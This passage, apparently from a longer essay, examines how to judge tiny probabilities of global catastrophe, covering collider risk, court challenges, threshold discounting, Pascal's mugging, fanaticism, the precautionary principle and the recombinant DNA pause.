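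The American judge Richard Posner tried to calculate whether RHIC was worth its risk, and Johnson examined the result. Posner valued ten years of research at $2.1 billion, based on an annual figure that he admitted to having plucked out of the air, and put the cost of building and running the collider at $1.7 billion. He estimated the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year and its cost, after discounting, at $500 trillion. In billions of dollars, the net benefit is

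2.1 − 1.7 − (10⁻⁶ × 500,000) = −0.1,

a loss of $100 million. Johnson then raised the value of the research to $3.0 billion and lowered the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000. He thought these numbers just as reasonable, and they gave a gain of $1.1 billion. Economists who study the extra pay that people demand for dangerous jobs put the value of a life at around $5 million, which would raise the expected loss from extinction alone to $30 billion. Including the benefits is right in principle, but here it makes the answer depend on prices that nobody can justify.

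Another objection was that such strict limits would stop many ordinary activities as well as colliders. Kent wanted specific examples before accepting this, and thought people could revise the limits if they proved impossible to apply consistently. He accepted that the limits might delay or prevent some interesting experiments. In RHIC's case, he thought more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could almost certainly have lowered the risk bounds a great deal.

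The later work by Ord and colleagues makes the objection harder to answer. Suppose a safety argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being unsound. To keep the total risk below 10⁻¹⁵ a year, the chance of disaster if the argument is unsound must be below 10⁻¹², or below 10⁻¹⁹ if future lives count. Deriving a smaller bound from the argument would not reduce this chance, so an experiment could meet these limits only if disaster was almost out of the question before anyone produced a safety argument. That may well be true of RHIC, but the further research Kent proposes would not establish it.

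### The asteroid test

Some people at CERN and Brookhaven considered a more lenient standard, which Kent calls the asteroid test. Under this test, a new risk of human extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk we already live with. The largest natural risk that scientists can estimate reasonably well is an asteroid impact. An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, and Kent lowered the risk by up to another factor of ten because people might survive, which gives a limit of about 10⁻⁹ a year. A more conservative version requires the new risk to be very small compared with that limit.

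The bound from exploding stars, 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, narrowly fails even the lenient version. The lowest of the Moon bounds passes by a factor of 500, but the bound for iron at RHIC's energy fails by a factor of 1,000. So whether RHIC passes depends on the same disputed choice of evidence as before.

Kent found that many thoughtful people liked the test, but he agreed with equally thoughtful people who thought it irrational. He argued that although everyone now alive will almost certainly die within 120 years, an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by saying that the number was tiny compared with natural deaths. He also noted that the asteroid risk is avoidable to some extent. In 2022 a NASA spacecraft changed the orbit of an asteroid about 160 metres across, although diverting one 10 kilometres across would be far harder.

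Applying the test to each experiment separately also misses their combined risk. A hundred experiments could each pass with a risk just under 10⁻⁹ a year, yet together they would be about a hundred times as dangerous as asteroids. The test is more useful for comparing the sizes of risks than for deciding whether an experiment may go ahead. It would be strange to prioritize a risk that is a millionth the size of one that people could reduce but mostly ignore.

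### Colliders in court

Kent wanted society to agree on acceptable risks before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and to involve experts who had no stake in it. No such agreement existed when the LHC was about to start, so opponents went to court. Johnson, a law professor, describes the cases. A Swiss court dismissed one because a treaty gives CERN immunity there. A German suit to make the government use its CERN membership to prevent operation at full power also failed. The European Court of Human Rights refused emergency measures in a short e-mail that gave no reasons.

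Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the US government in Hawaii for not preparing an environmental impact statement for the collider, which it had helped to pay for. In 2008 Judge Helen Gillmor ruled that American involvement was too slight to give her court jurisdiction. She added that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists".

None of these courts considered whether the LHC was dangerous, and Johnson thinks that American law would have given them little help. Under one test for a temporary ban, the plaintiffs must raise serious questions and show that they would suffer much more without a ban than the defendant would with one. The end of the world easily outweighs a delay to research, so the ruling would depend on whether the questions are serious. A judge might have only ten days to prepare for a hearing about physics that few physicists can follow.

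Normally the judge would turn to expert witnesses. American courts decide which scientific testimony to admit partly by asking whether others can test a theory and whether scientists generally accept it. Testing whether the LHC would destroy the Earth means running it, which is what the plaintiffs want to prevent. General acceptance is not much more useful as a test, because the plaintiffs argue that particle physicists have misjudged the danger of their own experiment.

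A federal appeals court applied a much simpler rule in 1946, in a case about a Kentucky coal mine whose operations might cause a landslide onto a railway. It overturned a decision in the mine's favour and declared that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Johnson thinks the reasoning fits the collider cases well. Taken literally, though, the rule would also prohibit railways. The trial judge had also found that some slipping of the ground was probable, even if a fatal accident was not, and nobody has shown anything similar about black holes.

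Johnson's own proposal is that judges should examine the people and methods behind a safety argument when they cannot judge the physics. He lists four things to look for:

- The theory may be too new or too changeable to rely on.
- The work may contain mistakes, which are more likely if it is complicated or depends on many assumptions or little data. Five of the eight white dwarfs in the LHC's safety argument came from a single paper published in 2007.
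- The assessors may have deceived themselves, for example because they belong to a close group that expects one answer.
- The assessors may have careers or money at stake.

Courts are useful for this because they can demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath. On a first look, Johnson thought CERN did badly because its main safety assessments came from people who worked there or had ties to it. He suggested that a drug company would cause a scandal if it relied on such a panel. He declined to say whether a judge should have stopped the collider.

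Some of the evidence in Johnson (2017), *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, can be read in more than one way. In 2003 a CERN panel relied on the expectation that tiny black holes evaporate. The next year William Unruh, a pioneer of that theory, questioned it, and CERN commissioned the study that used white dwarfs and neutron stars. Johnson sees a series of confident assurances that kept failing. But the new argument worked even if black holes do not evaporate, and a careful laboratory should replace a doubtful assumption with evidence. A remark by John Ellis, who helped write the LHC safety review, is more worrying. He told *Physics World* in 2010 that such reviews were "a foregone conclusion", which Johnson takes as apparent confirmation that CERN had been looking for a particular result.

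That later work also describes how physicists stopped discussing numbers. After Ellis gave a talk at CERN in 2008, an audience member remarked that he had "very wisely" not used the word "probability", and Ellis replied, "Absolutely." The questioner reasoned that critics could multiply any probability, however small, by an enormous loss. The astronomer Martin Rees had put the risk at no more than one in 50 million, but Ellis said he had contacted Rees and obtained a statement that Rees had never made an estimate and did not believe there was any risk. Jeffrey's arrangement is impossible if scientists announce only that an experiment is safe, because nobody else then has a probability to weigh against the stakes.

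Johnson suggests that courts also compare what experts say about their own experiments with what they say about other people's risks. The physicist Lisa Randall called the danger from the LHC "essentially nonexistent" and thought it reasonable to rely on experts about it. But when she wrote about the financial crisis, she warned that experts have conflicts of interest and that even unlikely events matter if their impact is large enough. She admitted she did not quite know how to deal with the limits of relying on experts. Lawyers can fairly ask a witness about such a difference, but the witness may have a good answer, since particle theories have passed far stricter tests than models of mortgage markets.

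Examining the assessors can show that a safety argument deserves less trust, but not that an experiment is dangerous. Critics have motives and blind spots too. Most frontier research is complicated, and the people who understand it best usually have a stake in it, so almost any large experiment would raise some of Johnson's concerns. Johnson gives no figure for how much doubt is enough to stop an experiment, so a judge would still have to decide that.

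## The view that some possibilities need no disproof

Nobody can supply evidence against every story in which everyone dies, including the silly ones, and hardly anyone thinks scientists should try, even though the principle that greater harm calls for more evidence seems to require it. People who dismiss a possibility without refuting it usually say that nobody can explain how it would happen, that its probability is too small to count, or that taking it seriously would let anyone with a frightening story control what they do.

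### Dropping a pencil

Ord and colleagues considered this problem as an objection to their own method. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, and if any safety argument may be wrong, their reasoning might seem to rule out dropping pencils. They replied that there is no plausible mechanism by which dropping a pencil would destroy the world, so it seems "just as likely" that the world would end because somebody did *not* drop it.

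The answer depends on comparing two options. If the disaster would kill N people, dropping the pencil adds

N × [P(disaster | drop) − P(disaster | hold)]

expected deaths. When the two probabilities are equal this comes to zero, however large N is, and nobody has to show that either probability is small.

The symmetry between acting and not acting fails once someone describes a mechanism by which only one of them could cause a catastrophe. Physicists had good reasons to doubt that RHIC would make a dangerous strangelet, but running the collider might conceivably make one and leaving it off could not. The same was true of the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite nitrogen in the air. Both possibilities needed an answer, but Arkani-Hamed's dragons did not, because nobody has suggested how colliding protons could make a dragon.

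New activities are harder to judge. People have dropped and held pencils for centuries, so neither option is likely to involve an unknown process. Exploding an atomic bomb was much less familiar than leaving it in its crate. In 1946, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller admitted a "distant probability" of the air catching fire. They had not worked out a mechanism, but it would have been odd to say that the air was just as likely to catch fire without a bomb. Physicists can also find a mechanism late, as they did in 2001 for black holes at colliders. The lack of a known mechanism is therefore good evidence against a catastrophe only where people understand the subject well enough that they would probably have found a mechanism if there were one.

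The two probabilities also have to match more closely as the stakes rise. With eight billion lives at stake, a difference of 10⁻¹² adds 0.008 expected deaths, which hardly matters. With the 10¹⁷ future lives that Kent counted, the same difference adds 100,000. A feeling that two things are about equally likely cannot be accurate to twelve decimal places. Yudkowsky (2007) raised this worry with far larger numbers in *Pascal's Mugging*, pointing out that if the probabilities do not cancel exactly, the tiny remainder will dominate the decision.

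### Probabilities too small to count

Another approach is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero, whatever the stakes. This would dismiss the pencil example, but also improbable events that have a plausible mechanism. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this approach in the early eighteenth century to deal with what became known as the St Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins 2ⁿ dollars if that happens on toss n. The chance of this is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible value of n adds one dollar to the average prize. Since n has no limit, the average is infinite, but few people would pay much to play.

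Later writers proposed specific probabilities below which a possibility can be ignored. According to Kosonen's doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), the French naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because it was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within the day, which reasonable people ignore. The Marquis de Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's chance of dying within 24 hours and a 37-year-old's, which he thought nobody worried about. The philosopher Bradley Monton has suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, though he thinks the threshold can reasonably differ from person to person.

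In the simplest version of the rule, one drops every outcome whose probability is below the threshold ε, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and takes the average. If p(o) is the probability of outcome o and u(o) measures how good it is, the value of an option is

V = Σ p(o) u(o) / Σ p(o),

where both sums include only outcomes with p(o) ≥ ε. Suppose that an experiment brings a benefit B unless it kills everyone, which has probability q. If q is below ε then V = B, exactly as if the experiment were safe. Jeffrey's rule lowers the acceptable probability as the possible loss grows, but under this one the size of the loss makes no difference.

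Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people who always choose the option with the highest average payoff will, with high probability, end up "poor and on death's door". The usual argument for choosing this way is that it does best in the long run. Monton's reply, as Wilkinson explains it in *In defence of fanaticism*, is that people live only once and make too few decisions for the gains and losses to even out. Wilkinson finds this reasonable for someone thinking about their own life, but less so for moral decisions, because how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people. Similarly, many laboratories run dangerous experiments over many years, and together they may get closer to the long run than any one scientist does.

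Nicholas Smith's defence is that nobody can work out probabilities with unlimited precision, so a rule that lets people ignore outcomes of probability zero must allow some margin of error, and therefore let them ignore outcomes with probabilities very close to zero. Wilkinson objects that the new rule needs a margin too. If people may ignore any probability below ε, they may ignore any below 2ε, then 3ε, and so on until they may ignore everything. Precision is also sometimes possible. Ord and colleagues remark that nobody could run a lottery without getting probabilities below one in a million right.

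According to Wilkinson, Smith prefers a version in which the threshold depends on the choice. When an option has finitely many possible outcomes, the threshold is set below the probability of the least likely one. This version handles the St Petersburg game, but no one could use it to dismiss the risk from an experiment whose two possible outcomes are a discovery and the death of everyone, because both outcomes would be above the threshold.

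Whether the collider risks can be dismissed also depends heavily on the choice of threshold. The upper bounds on the risk from strangelets are 2 × 10⁻⁸, based on exploding stars, and 2 × 10⁻¹¹, based on iron on the Moon. Either is low enough to dismiss the risk under Buffon's threshold or Condorcet's, but not under Monton's. The bound of 2 × 10⁻²⁶ on vacuum decay is low enough even under Monton's, provided that the chance of an error in the argument adds almost nothing to the risk.

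### Many small risks

Buffon's own example shows how ignoring risks below a threshold can go wrong. A man who faces a 1-in-10,000 chance of death every day has a 3.6 per cent chance of dying within the year. If he ignores the risk each morning because it is below the threshold, he will never make a will.

Experiments can add up in the same way, which was also a weakness of the asteroid test. Suppose that the threshold is one in a million and that laboratories plan 10,000 independent experiments, each with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ of killing everyone. Each laboratory finds its own risk below the threshold and goes ahead. The chance that at least one experiment ends in disaster is

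1 − (1 − 5 × 10⁻⁷)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.5 per cent.

For a population of eight billion, that is about 40 million expected deaths, and every laboratory has counted its own share as zero.

Kosonen gives two similar cases. In one, somebody fires a gun into the air above a crowd at a celebration. The shot briefly excites everyone, and each person's chance of being hit is small enough to ignore, so the shot seems good for each of them, although the bullet will very probably hit someone. In the other, an asteroid is heading for the Earth, and each of many defence systems has a tiny chance of stopping it. Together they would almost certainly succeed, but if all the operators ignore their own small chance, none of them fires.

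The obvious fix is to apply the threshold to the group. The 10,000 laboratories would then treat their plans as one decision with a risk of 0.5 per cent, and could not ignore it. Kosonen points out that what one person should do would then depend on choices that other people face, even people far away whom his actions will not affect. A laboratory could run an experiment if it were the only one, but not if thousands of others were planning something similar. This dependence seems acceptable when all the laboratories endanger the same planet. A worse problem is deciding what belongs in the group. The group could be this year's collider experiments, all of physics, or every risky thing that people will ever do, and if it is large enough, almost any risk will exceed the threshold.

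Describing a risk in more detail can also cause it to be ignored. Suppose that a collider has a 5 × 10⁻⁶ chance of destroying the Earth over ten years, and that outcomes with a probability below one in a million are ignored. The risk is above this threshold if destruction counts as one outcome. If destruction in each year counts as a separate outcome, each has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁷, so all ten are ignored. Kosonen suggests solving this by counting outcomes as the same if they are equally good or bad.

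Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, construct a more careful rule called tail discounting. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and sets aside those at either end whose combined probability is below the threshold, using them only to break ties. Splitting a disaster into ten versions no longer gets it dismissed, because all ten are still at the bottom of the ranking and their probabilities are added together.

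Beckstead and Thomas do not endorse tail discounting, because it makes too much depend on which side of the threshold a risk falls. If the threshold is one in a million and two experiments bring the same benefits, tail discounting favours one with a 0.9-in-a-million chance of killing everyone over one with a 1.1-in-a-million chance of killing one person, a choice that a safety board would be unlikely to accept.

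In a blog post, Pruss (2022) proposes trimming extreme values instead of ignoring them, so that anything worse than a cut-off counts as only as bad as the cut-off. He thinks this can also answer the objection that small probabilities add up over a long enough run. For a single experiment, though, the cut-off would probably fall at the level of an ordinary failure, such as a broken magnet, and everyone's death would count as no worse than that.

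Other problems affect most versions of the rule. Kosonen shows that people who discount can end up paying for something they could have kept for free, because combining several gambles into one can push their probabilities below the threshold. In a raffle with ten million different prizes, every outcome has a probability below one in a million, but nobody should ignore all of them. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise procedure for handling such cases either brings back the verdicts that discounting was supposed to avoid or produces circular preferences. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that excluding a possibility distorts every other choice it bears on, so that a laboratory that treats disaster as impossible, for example, has no reason to buy even the cheapest safeguard against it.

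### Pascal's mugging

The case for discounting gets much of its appeal from a story Yudkowsky made up. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. Even 3↑↑↑3, with one arrow fewer, is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) more than seven trillion layers high.

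A common way of assigning probabilities before seeing any evidence is to halve the probability for each extra bit of information needed to state the hypothesis. A few symbols are enough to name 3↑↑↑↑3, so the claimed number of victims can grow far faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky worried that an AI that reasoned strictly in this way would hand over the money, and might let such threats override all its other goals.

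One reader of the post thought the two possibilities cancelled out, as they do for the pencil. Refusing might save the people as easily as kill them, just as typing a random row of letters might. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. With so many lives at stake, even a very slight tendency of that kind is enough to break the symmetry.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the story into a dialogue with smaller numbers. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers the mathematician Blaise Pascal a deal. Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him, and he puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The expected gain is

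10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days,

and Pascal, who has committed himself to maximising the expected number of happy days, hands over the wallet. If he had named a lower probability, the mugger could have promised more.

Nearly everyone agrees that Pascal should keep his wallet, but they disagree about why. One proposed reason is discounting. Yudkowsky wondered whether he had "an instinct to resist exploitation" by arguments that anyone could make. A person whose policy was to pay could be exploited by every later stranger who named a bigger number, and strangers can name any number they like. One reader of the post made much the same complaint, that anyone could control such a person with a few unfounded claims.

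Avoiding exploitation is a good reason to give no weight to stakes that someone has merely asserted. It also supports the RHIC panel's refusal to let objectors assume arbitrarily poor physics. But a claim with evidence behind it is not a mugging just because the stakes are high. The critics of colliders did not invent the size of the Earth's population, and anyone could check the papers on strange matter.

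Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, discusses a repair that lowers the probability instead. Of N people, only a few can ever be in a position to decide the fate of all N, so the chance of being one of them should start at about 1/N. Multiplying that chance by N lives cancels the advantage of naming a larger number. But if N is large enough, no evidence could ever overcome such a low starting probability. In Yudkowsky's version, even after the stranger tears a fiery hole in the sky to prove his powers, the listener has to conclude that he is lying about the number of lives. The listener would also have to reject a well-supported theory of physics if it implied that humanity could have that many descendants.

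Ordinary catastrophes don't raise this problem. Evidence as strong as correctly predicting about 33 coin tosses in a row is enough to overcome a starting probability of one in eight billion. Yudkowsky complained that even Bostrom's figures were too small to illustrate his point, because he would give odds longer than 1 in 10¹⁸ against a random stranger having such powers.

### The case for not discounting

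Wilkinson defends the view philosophers call *fanaticism*, which the mugging is supposed to make look absurd. According to this view, for any probability ε above zero, however small, and any finite value v, there is some finite value V large enough that a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain. Anyone who ranks options by expected value must accept this if value has no upper limit, because V only has to exceed v/ε.

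Wilkinson imagines a choice between two uses for $2,000. One would certainly save a life from malaria. The other would fund research with a tiny chance of letting infinitely many blissful lives exist in the far future. Wilkinson shares the intuition that one should save the life, but he doubts that intuitions about tiny probabilities are reliable. In one experiment, many people judged an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk. In another, jurors were as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million.

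These mistakes show that people often ignore risks they shouldn't, which is a reason to distrust the habit that Buffon made into a rule. But because the mistakes don't establish that every tiny probability deserves attention, Wilkinson relies more on the problems that follow from rejecting fanaticism.

Beckstead and Thomas explain that cost with a story about a deathbed. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years, with a 99.9 per cent chance of working. Ten times as much life seems well worth an extra 0.1 per cent risk. The devil then offers 100 years at 0.999², then 1,000 years at 0.999³, and so on. Each exchange looks as good as the one before. After 693 exchanges the ticket has about an even chance of working. After 50,000 it promises 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and the chance that it works is

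0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻²².

The dying person has made 50,000 apparently sensible trades and will almost certainly be dead by morning.

To avoid this result, someone has to refuse one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking gambles faces one of three problems. If the theory is "reckless", even a tiny chance of a large enough prize beats any sure thing. If it is "timid", at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight drop in its probability. If it is neither, it must allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

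Timid theories include those that discount tiny probabilities and those that put an upper limit on value. If value has an upper limit and ten billion happy years come close enough to it, a coin toss between those years and an hour of misery is better than one between 10⁸⁰ happy years and an hour and one second of misery. Kosonen applies the same reasoning to bad outcomes. If badness also has a limit, a chance of one extra lollipop can make up for an equal chance of vastly many more miserable lives.

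Timidity also makes decisions depend on irrelevant facts. If value has a limit, the value of helping people now depends on how much good there has already been, including in distant galaxies or ancient Egypt. Russell (2021) examines this objection in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*. Kosonen reports that the principle that unaffected parts of the world should not matter conflicts with the principle that improving a gamble's prizes without changing their probabilities improves the gamble, which is at least as hard to give up. Wilkinson argues in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that a version of the argument still holds.

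Reckless theories have problems too. Under them, one can construct a gamble similar to the St Petersburg game that is better than every one of its possible results. With very weak further assumptions, they also imply that any chance of an infinite reward, however small, is better than any certain finite reward. Beckstead and Thomas do not recommend either kind of theory.

The paradox needs stakes that can grow without limit, which most arguments about dangerous experiments don't involve. If the worst outcome is the death of everyone now alive, no mugger can raise the stakes beyond that, so Kent was not being fanatical when he multiplied RHIC's bounds by the world's population. His step from present people to 10¹⁷ future lives is more open to that charge, because the number depends on assumptions about the future, and more generous assumptions would make it larger. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger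 Strikes Again* exploits this with a mugger who uses plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and is therefore harder to dismiss than one who claims magic powers.

### When the probability is not tiny

Yudkowsky came to regret inventing the term "Pascal's mugging" because people often use it when they only mean that the stakes are enormous. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Pascal's mugging* also corrects this usage, and compares efforts to prevent human extinction to voting. One vote is very unlikely to decide an election, but that does not make it unlikely that someone will win. Similarly, a donor may have only a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe that is quite likely. Discounting the donor's chance does not show that the catastrophe is improbable, and if every donor discounts their own chance, they are in the position of Kosonen's asteroid defenders.

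None of the three grounds therefore covers engineered flu viruses. A virus that spreads between people and kills them is a familiar mechanism, and those who worry about laboratory accidents put the probability well above 10⁻¹⁶. Many of those who worry about AI also give probabilities far above any threshold, though their critics doubt that the mechanism is plausible. A discounting rule cannot settle such disputes, because it applies only after people have agreed that the probability is tiny. If one expert estimates one in a billion and another estimates one in a hundred, they have to resolve that disagreement first.

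## The view that safety must be shown before the work begins

Experts may disagree for years about whether the chance of a catastrophe is one in a hundred or one in a billion, and meanwhile somebody has to decide whether the work can start. One view is that the people who want to do the work must first show that it is safe. If they can't, they have to wait, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous. Häggström wants this rule for AI developers, and some critics of gain-of-function research (experiments expected to make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful) want it for virologists. This rule is the strictest of a family of rules known as the precautionary principle.

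### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known weak version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, governments should not postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage just because the science is uncertain. A government may not wait for proof that a chemical is poisoning a river, but it still has to compare the costs and benefits of acting. Jeffrey's skater already follows this weak rule, since he stays off the ice when the chance of its breaking is too high, without waiting to be certain that it will.

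The strong version of this view shifts the burden of proof to the people who propose an action. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) apply it to any action with a suspected risk of severe harm to public health or the environment worldwide. They argue that nobody should take such an action without "scientific near-certainty about its safety".

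This rule settles who must produce the evidence, but "near-certainty" does not specify how much they need. In ordinary speech, someone who is 99.9 per cent sure is nearly certain, but a 0.1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to eight million expected deaths. The strong rule therefore still needs a figure for acceptable risk, like those Kent tried to work out for colliders.

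### Ruin

Nobody could apply the strong rule to everything, because nobody can be nearly certain that even a new bus route will never hurt anyone. Taleb and colleagues confine it to ruin, meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, with human extinction as the extreme case. A gambler can recover from losing half his money but not from losing all of it. For harm that stays local, they accept the usual weighing of costs and benefits. They include small-scale nuclear power here, because scientists have studied its accidents thoroughly and the damage is far from global. They apply the strong rule to genetically modified crops, because these can crossbreed with wild plants and spread irreversibly.

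Taleb and colleagues argue that people who keep taking the same small risk of ruin will almost certainly be ruined eventually. At 1 in 10,000 each time, the chance of ruin is 63 per cent after 10,000 repetitions and 99.3 per cent after 50,000. Anyone who accepts such a risk once because it is small has the same reason to accept it the next time. Taleb and colleagues therefore conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

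That conclusion is too strong because it assumes the risk never shrinks. If the first risk is 1 in 10,000 and each later one is half the one before, the total never exceeds 1 in 5,000. The argument is a good reason to limit the total risk humanity takes, as was the example of the 10,000 laboratories that each ignored their own small share, but it does not show that each individual risk is unacceptable.

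Their other argument is that ruin does infinite harm. They measure harm by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts, and ruin lasts forever. Any probability above zero, multiplied by infinite harm, gives infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

But Häggström pointed out that crossing a street also has some chance of setting off a global catastrophe, and so does staying at home. If both options have infinite expected harm, the calculation cannot rank them. Taleb and colleagues avoid this by treating everyday risks as "practically of probability zero", on the ground that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations a day for three billion years. Strong precaution therefore also depends on ignoring some tiny probabilities, which raises all the difficulties of setting a threshold. They add that otherwise we would not be here, which is true, but it is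 also why Tegmark and Bostrom thought our survival was poor evidence that such catastrophes are unlikely.

The rule also requires someone to decide which risks are ruinous. Taleb and colleagues think analysis can show whether a harm would spread without showing how likely it is. In their main example, they show that modified genes could spread widely but say much less about how this would lead to irreversible disaster, which suggests that others could easily make similar claims of ruin. The most specific disaster they discuss is a failure of the food supply, which growing a single crop everywhere can cause without genetic engineering, as it did in the nineteenth-century potato famine. They would answer that the rule is meant for unknown mechanisms. That is a fair point about a poorly understood technology, but it also lets critics of almost any new organism invoke the rule.

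### Whether precaution forbids inaction too

The best-known objection to strong precaution comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that it forbids inaction as well as action. Bans have risks too. Keeping a drug off the market may let patients die, and closing nuclear plants may mean burning more coal. A rule that nobody may act without proof of safety would therefore block bans as well. Sunstein thinks strong precaution seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others, partly due to what he calls a false belief that nature is benign.

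Taleb and colleagues reply that their rule covers only ruin, so it does not apply to most of these examples. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic, for example, does not cause everyone else to be run over. They also say they trust nature because of its track record, not because they think it is benign. A natural variation that could have ended all life has had billions of years to do so.

The first reply is convincing where only one of the options could cause ruin. Nobody suggested that leaving RHIC switched off might destroy the Earth, so for colliders Sunstein's objection amounts only to the loss of some physics research. The objection is much stronger when inaction could also end in ruin. A programme to deflect asteroids might go wrong, but without one an asteroid might hit. Taleb and colleagues advise removing the causes of a threat rather than adding new interventions, which tend to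 have unforeseen effects. This is sensible advice about pollution, but stopping an asteroid requires an intervention.

Delay can also do serious harm that falls short of ruin. Golden rice is genetically modified to contain a precursor of vitamin A and could help people whose diets lack the vitamin. Taleb and colleagues prefer alternatives such as vitamin supplements. They compare using famine to argue for modified crops to urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money. The comparison works only if modified rice might cause ruin, which is the point in dispute.

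During the first debate about genetic engineering, Science for the People's *Gene Implantation*, published in an activist magazine, argued that five or ten years of cautious research made sense because the social benefits would be worth as much in 25 years as in 20. That may be true for society as a whole, but not for a patient who needs a resulting drug in year 21. The argument is stronger for experiments whose benefits are remote and whose harm would be permanent, because people can later reverse a decision to wait.

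### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists have twice held back from their own research because of dangers that nobody had demonstrated. The first case involved recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg of Stanford University was planning to join DNA from a monkey virus, SV40, with bacterial genes. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, phoned him to object. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

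The fear was that a bacterium carrying DNA from the virus SV40 might infect people and give them cancer. According to the US National Academies, biologists thought this unlikely but could not dismiss it. *Escherichia coli*, the bacterium that laboratories used, commonly lives in the human gut, and SV40 causes cancer in mice and hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. If such a bacterium had spread from person to person, it might have killed a large share of humanity. But many of the hazards under discussion were smaller, such as infections among laboratory staff.

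In 1974 a committee led by Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until the hazards were better assessed or could be contained. According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, about 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, and on the last morning they voted overwhelmingly for the statement "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Only four or five people opposed the final document, among them James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA.

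The pause was a form of strong precaution, but the Asilomar agreement did not require proof of safety before any work began. Instead, the scientists matched the safeguards to how dangerous each kind of experiment seemed. The safest experiments needed only the precautions of a hospital laboratory, while the riskiest needed sealed cabinets and often bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory. The scientists ruled out a few experiments and expected to relax the rules as they learned more.

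The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, turned the agreement into official guidelines in 1976. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time, admits in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months but contained no procedure for revising them. They barely changed for two and a half years.

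The French biologist Philippe Kourilsky, who was at Asilomar, pointed to a deeper problem when he wondered how anyone could find out the truth without experimenting and "without taking a minimum of risk". In the preface to his memoir, Fredrickson concedes that the rules "paradoxically hobbled" attempts to measure the risks.

### The polyoma experiments

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH proposed to test the fear. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice and can cause tumours in rodents but is not known to harm people. If bacteria carrying polyoma DNA could infect a mouse, bacteria carrying the DNA of a human virus might infect people. If they could not, at least one version of the fear would look much less plausible.

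*Doomsday*, a 1970s report in Time magazine, describes a sealed trailer behind barbed wire on the NIH campus, where researchers planned "worst case" experiments with animal tumour viruses. In May 1977 opponents sued to stop the Rowe and Martin study. A court refused in March 1978, finding that the NIH had taken "a hard look" at the consequences. Strong precaution, applied literally, would have favoured the opponents, since nobody could be nearly certain beforehand that the experiment was safe. But stopping it would have left everyone with less evidence about the danger the opponents feared.

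In *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) found that injected viral DNA was between 10,000 and 100,000 times less efficient at infecting mice than the whole virus, and that mice that ate the DNA did not become infected at all. In related tests, the group fed or injected mice with live bacteria that carried a copy of the viral DNA, and found no infections. Putting the DNA into these bacteria had apparently made it much less dangerous than the virus it came from.

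Critics thought the test had been too easy to pass. A column in the environmental magazine Grist summarises the work of the historian Susan Wright, who found a transcript of a 1976 meeting at which NIH scientists planned the study. They chose weakened bacteria, although one of them thought known pathogens made more scientific sense, and another remarked that it was "molecular politics, not molecular biology". According to the column, some test animals developed tumours anyway, though these may not be the same tests as those in which the mice stayed uninfected. The column also accuses scientists of lying, which these remarks do not prove.

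The experiments used weakened bacteria and one mouse virus, so they could not show what a hardier strain would do or that every other gene is harmless. But most laboratories were working with K-12, a harmless strain of *E. coli*, so weakened bacteria were a reasonable stand-in. The experiments were better evidence about ordinary research than about the most dangerous organism somebody might make.

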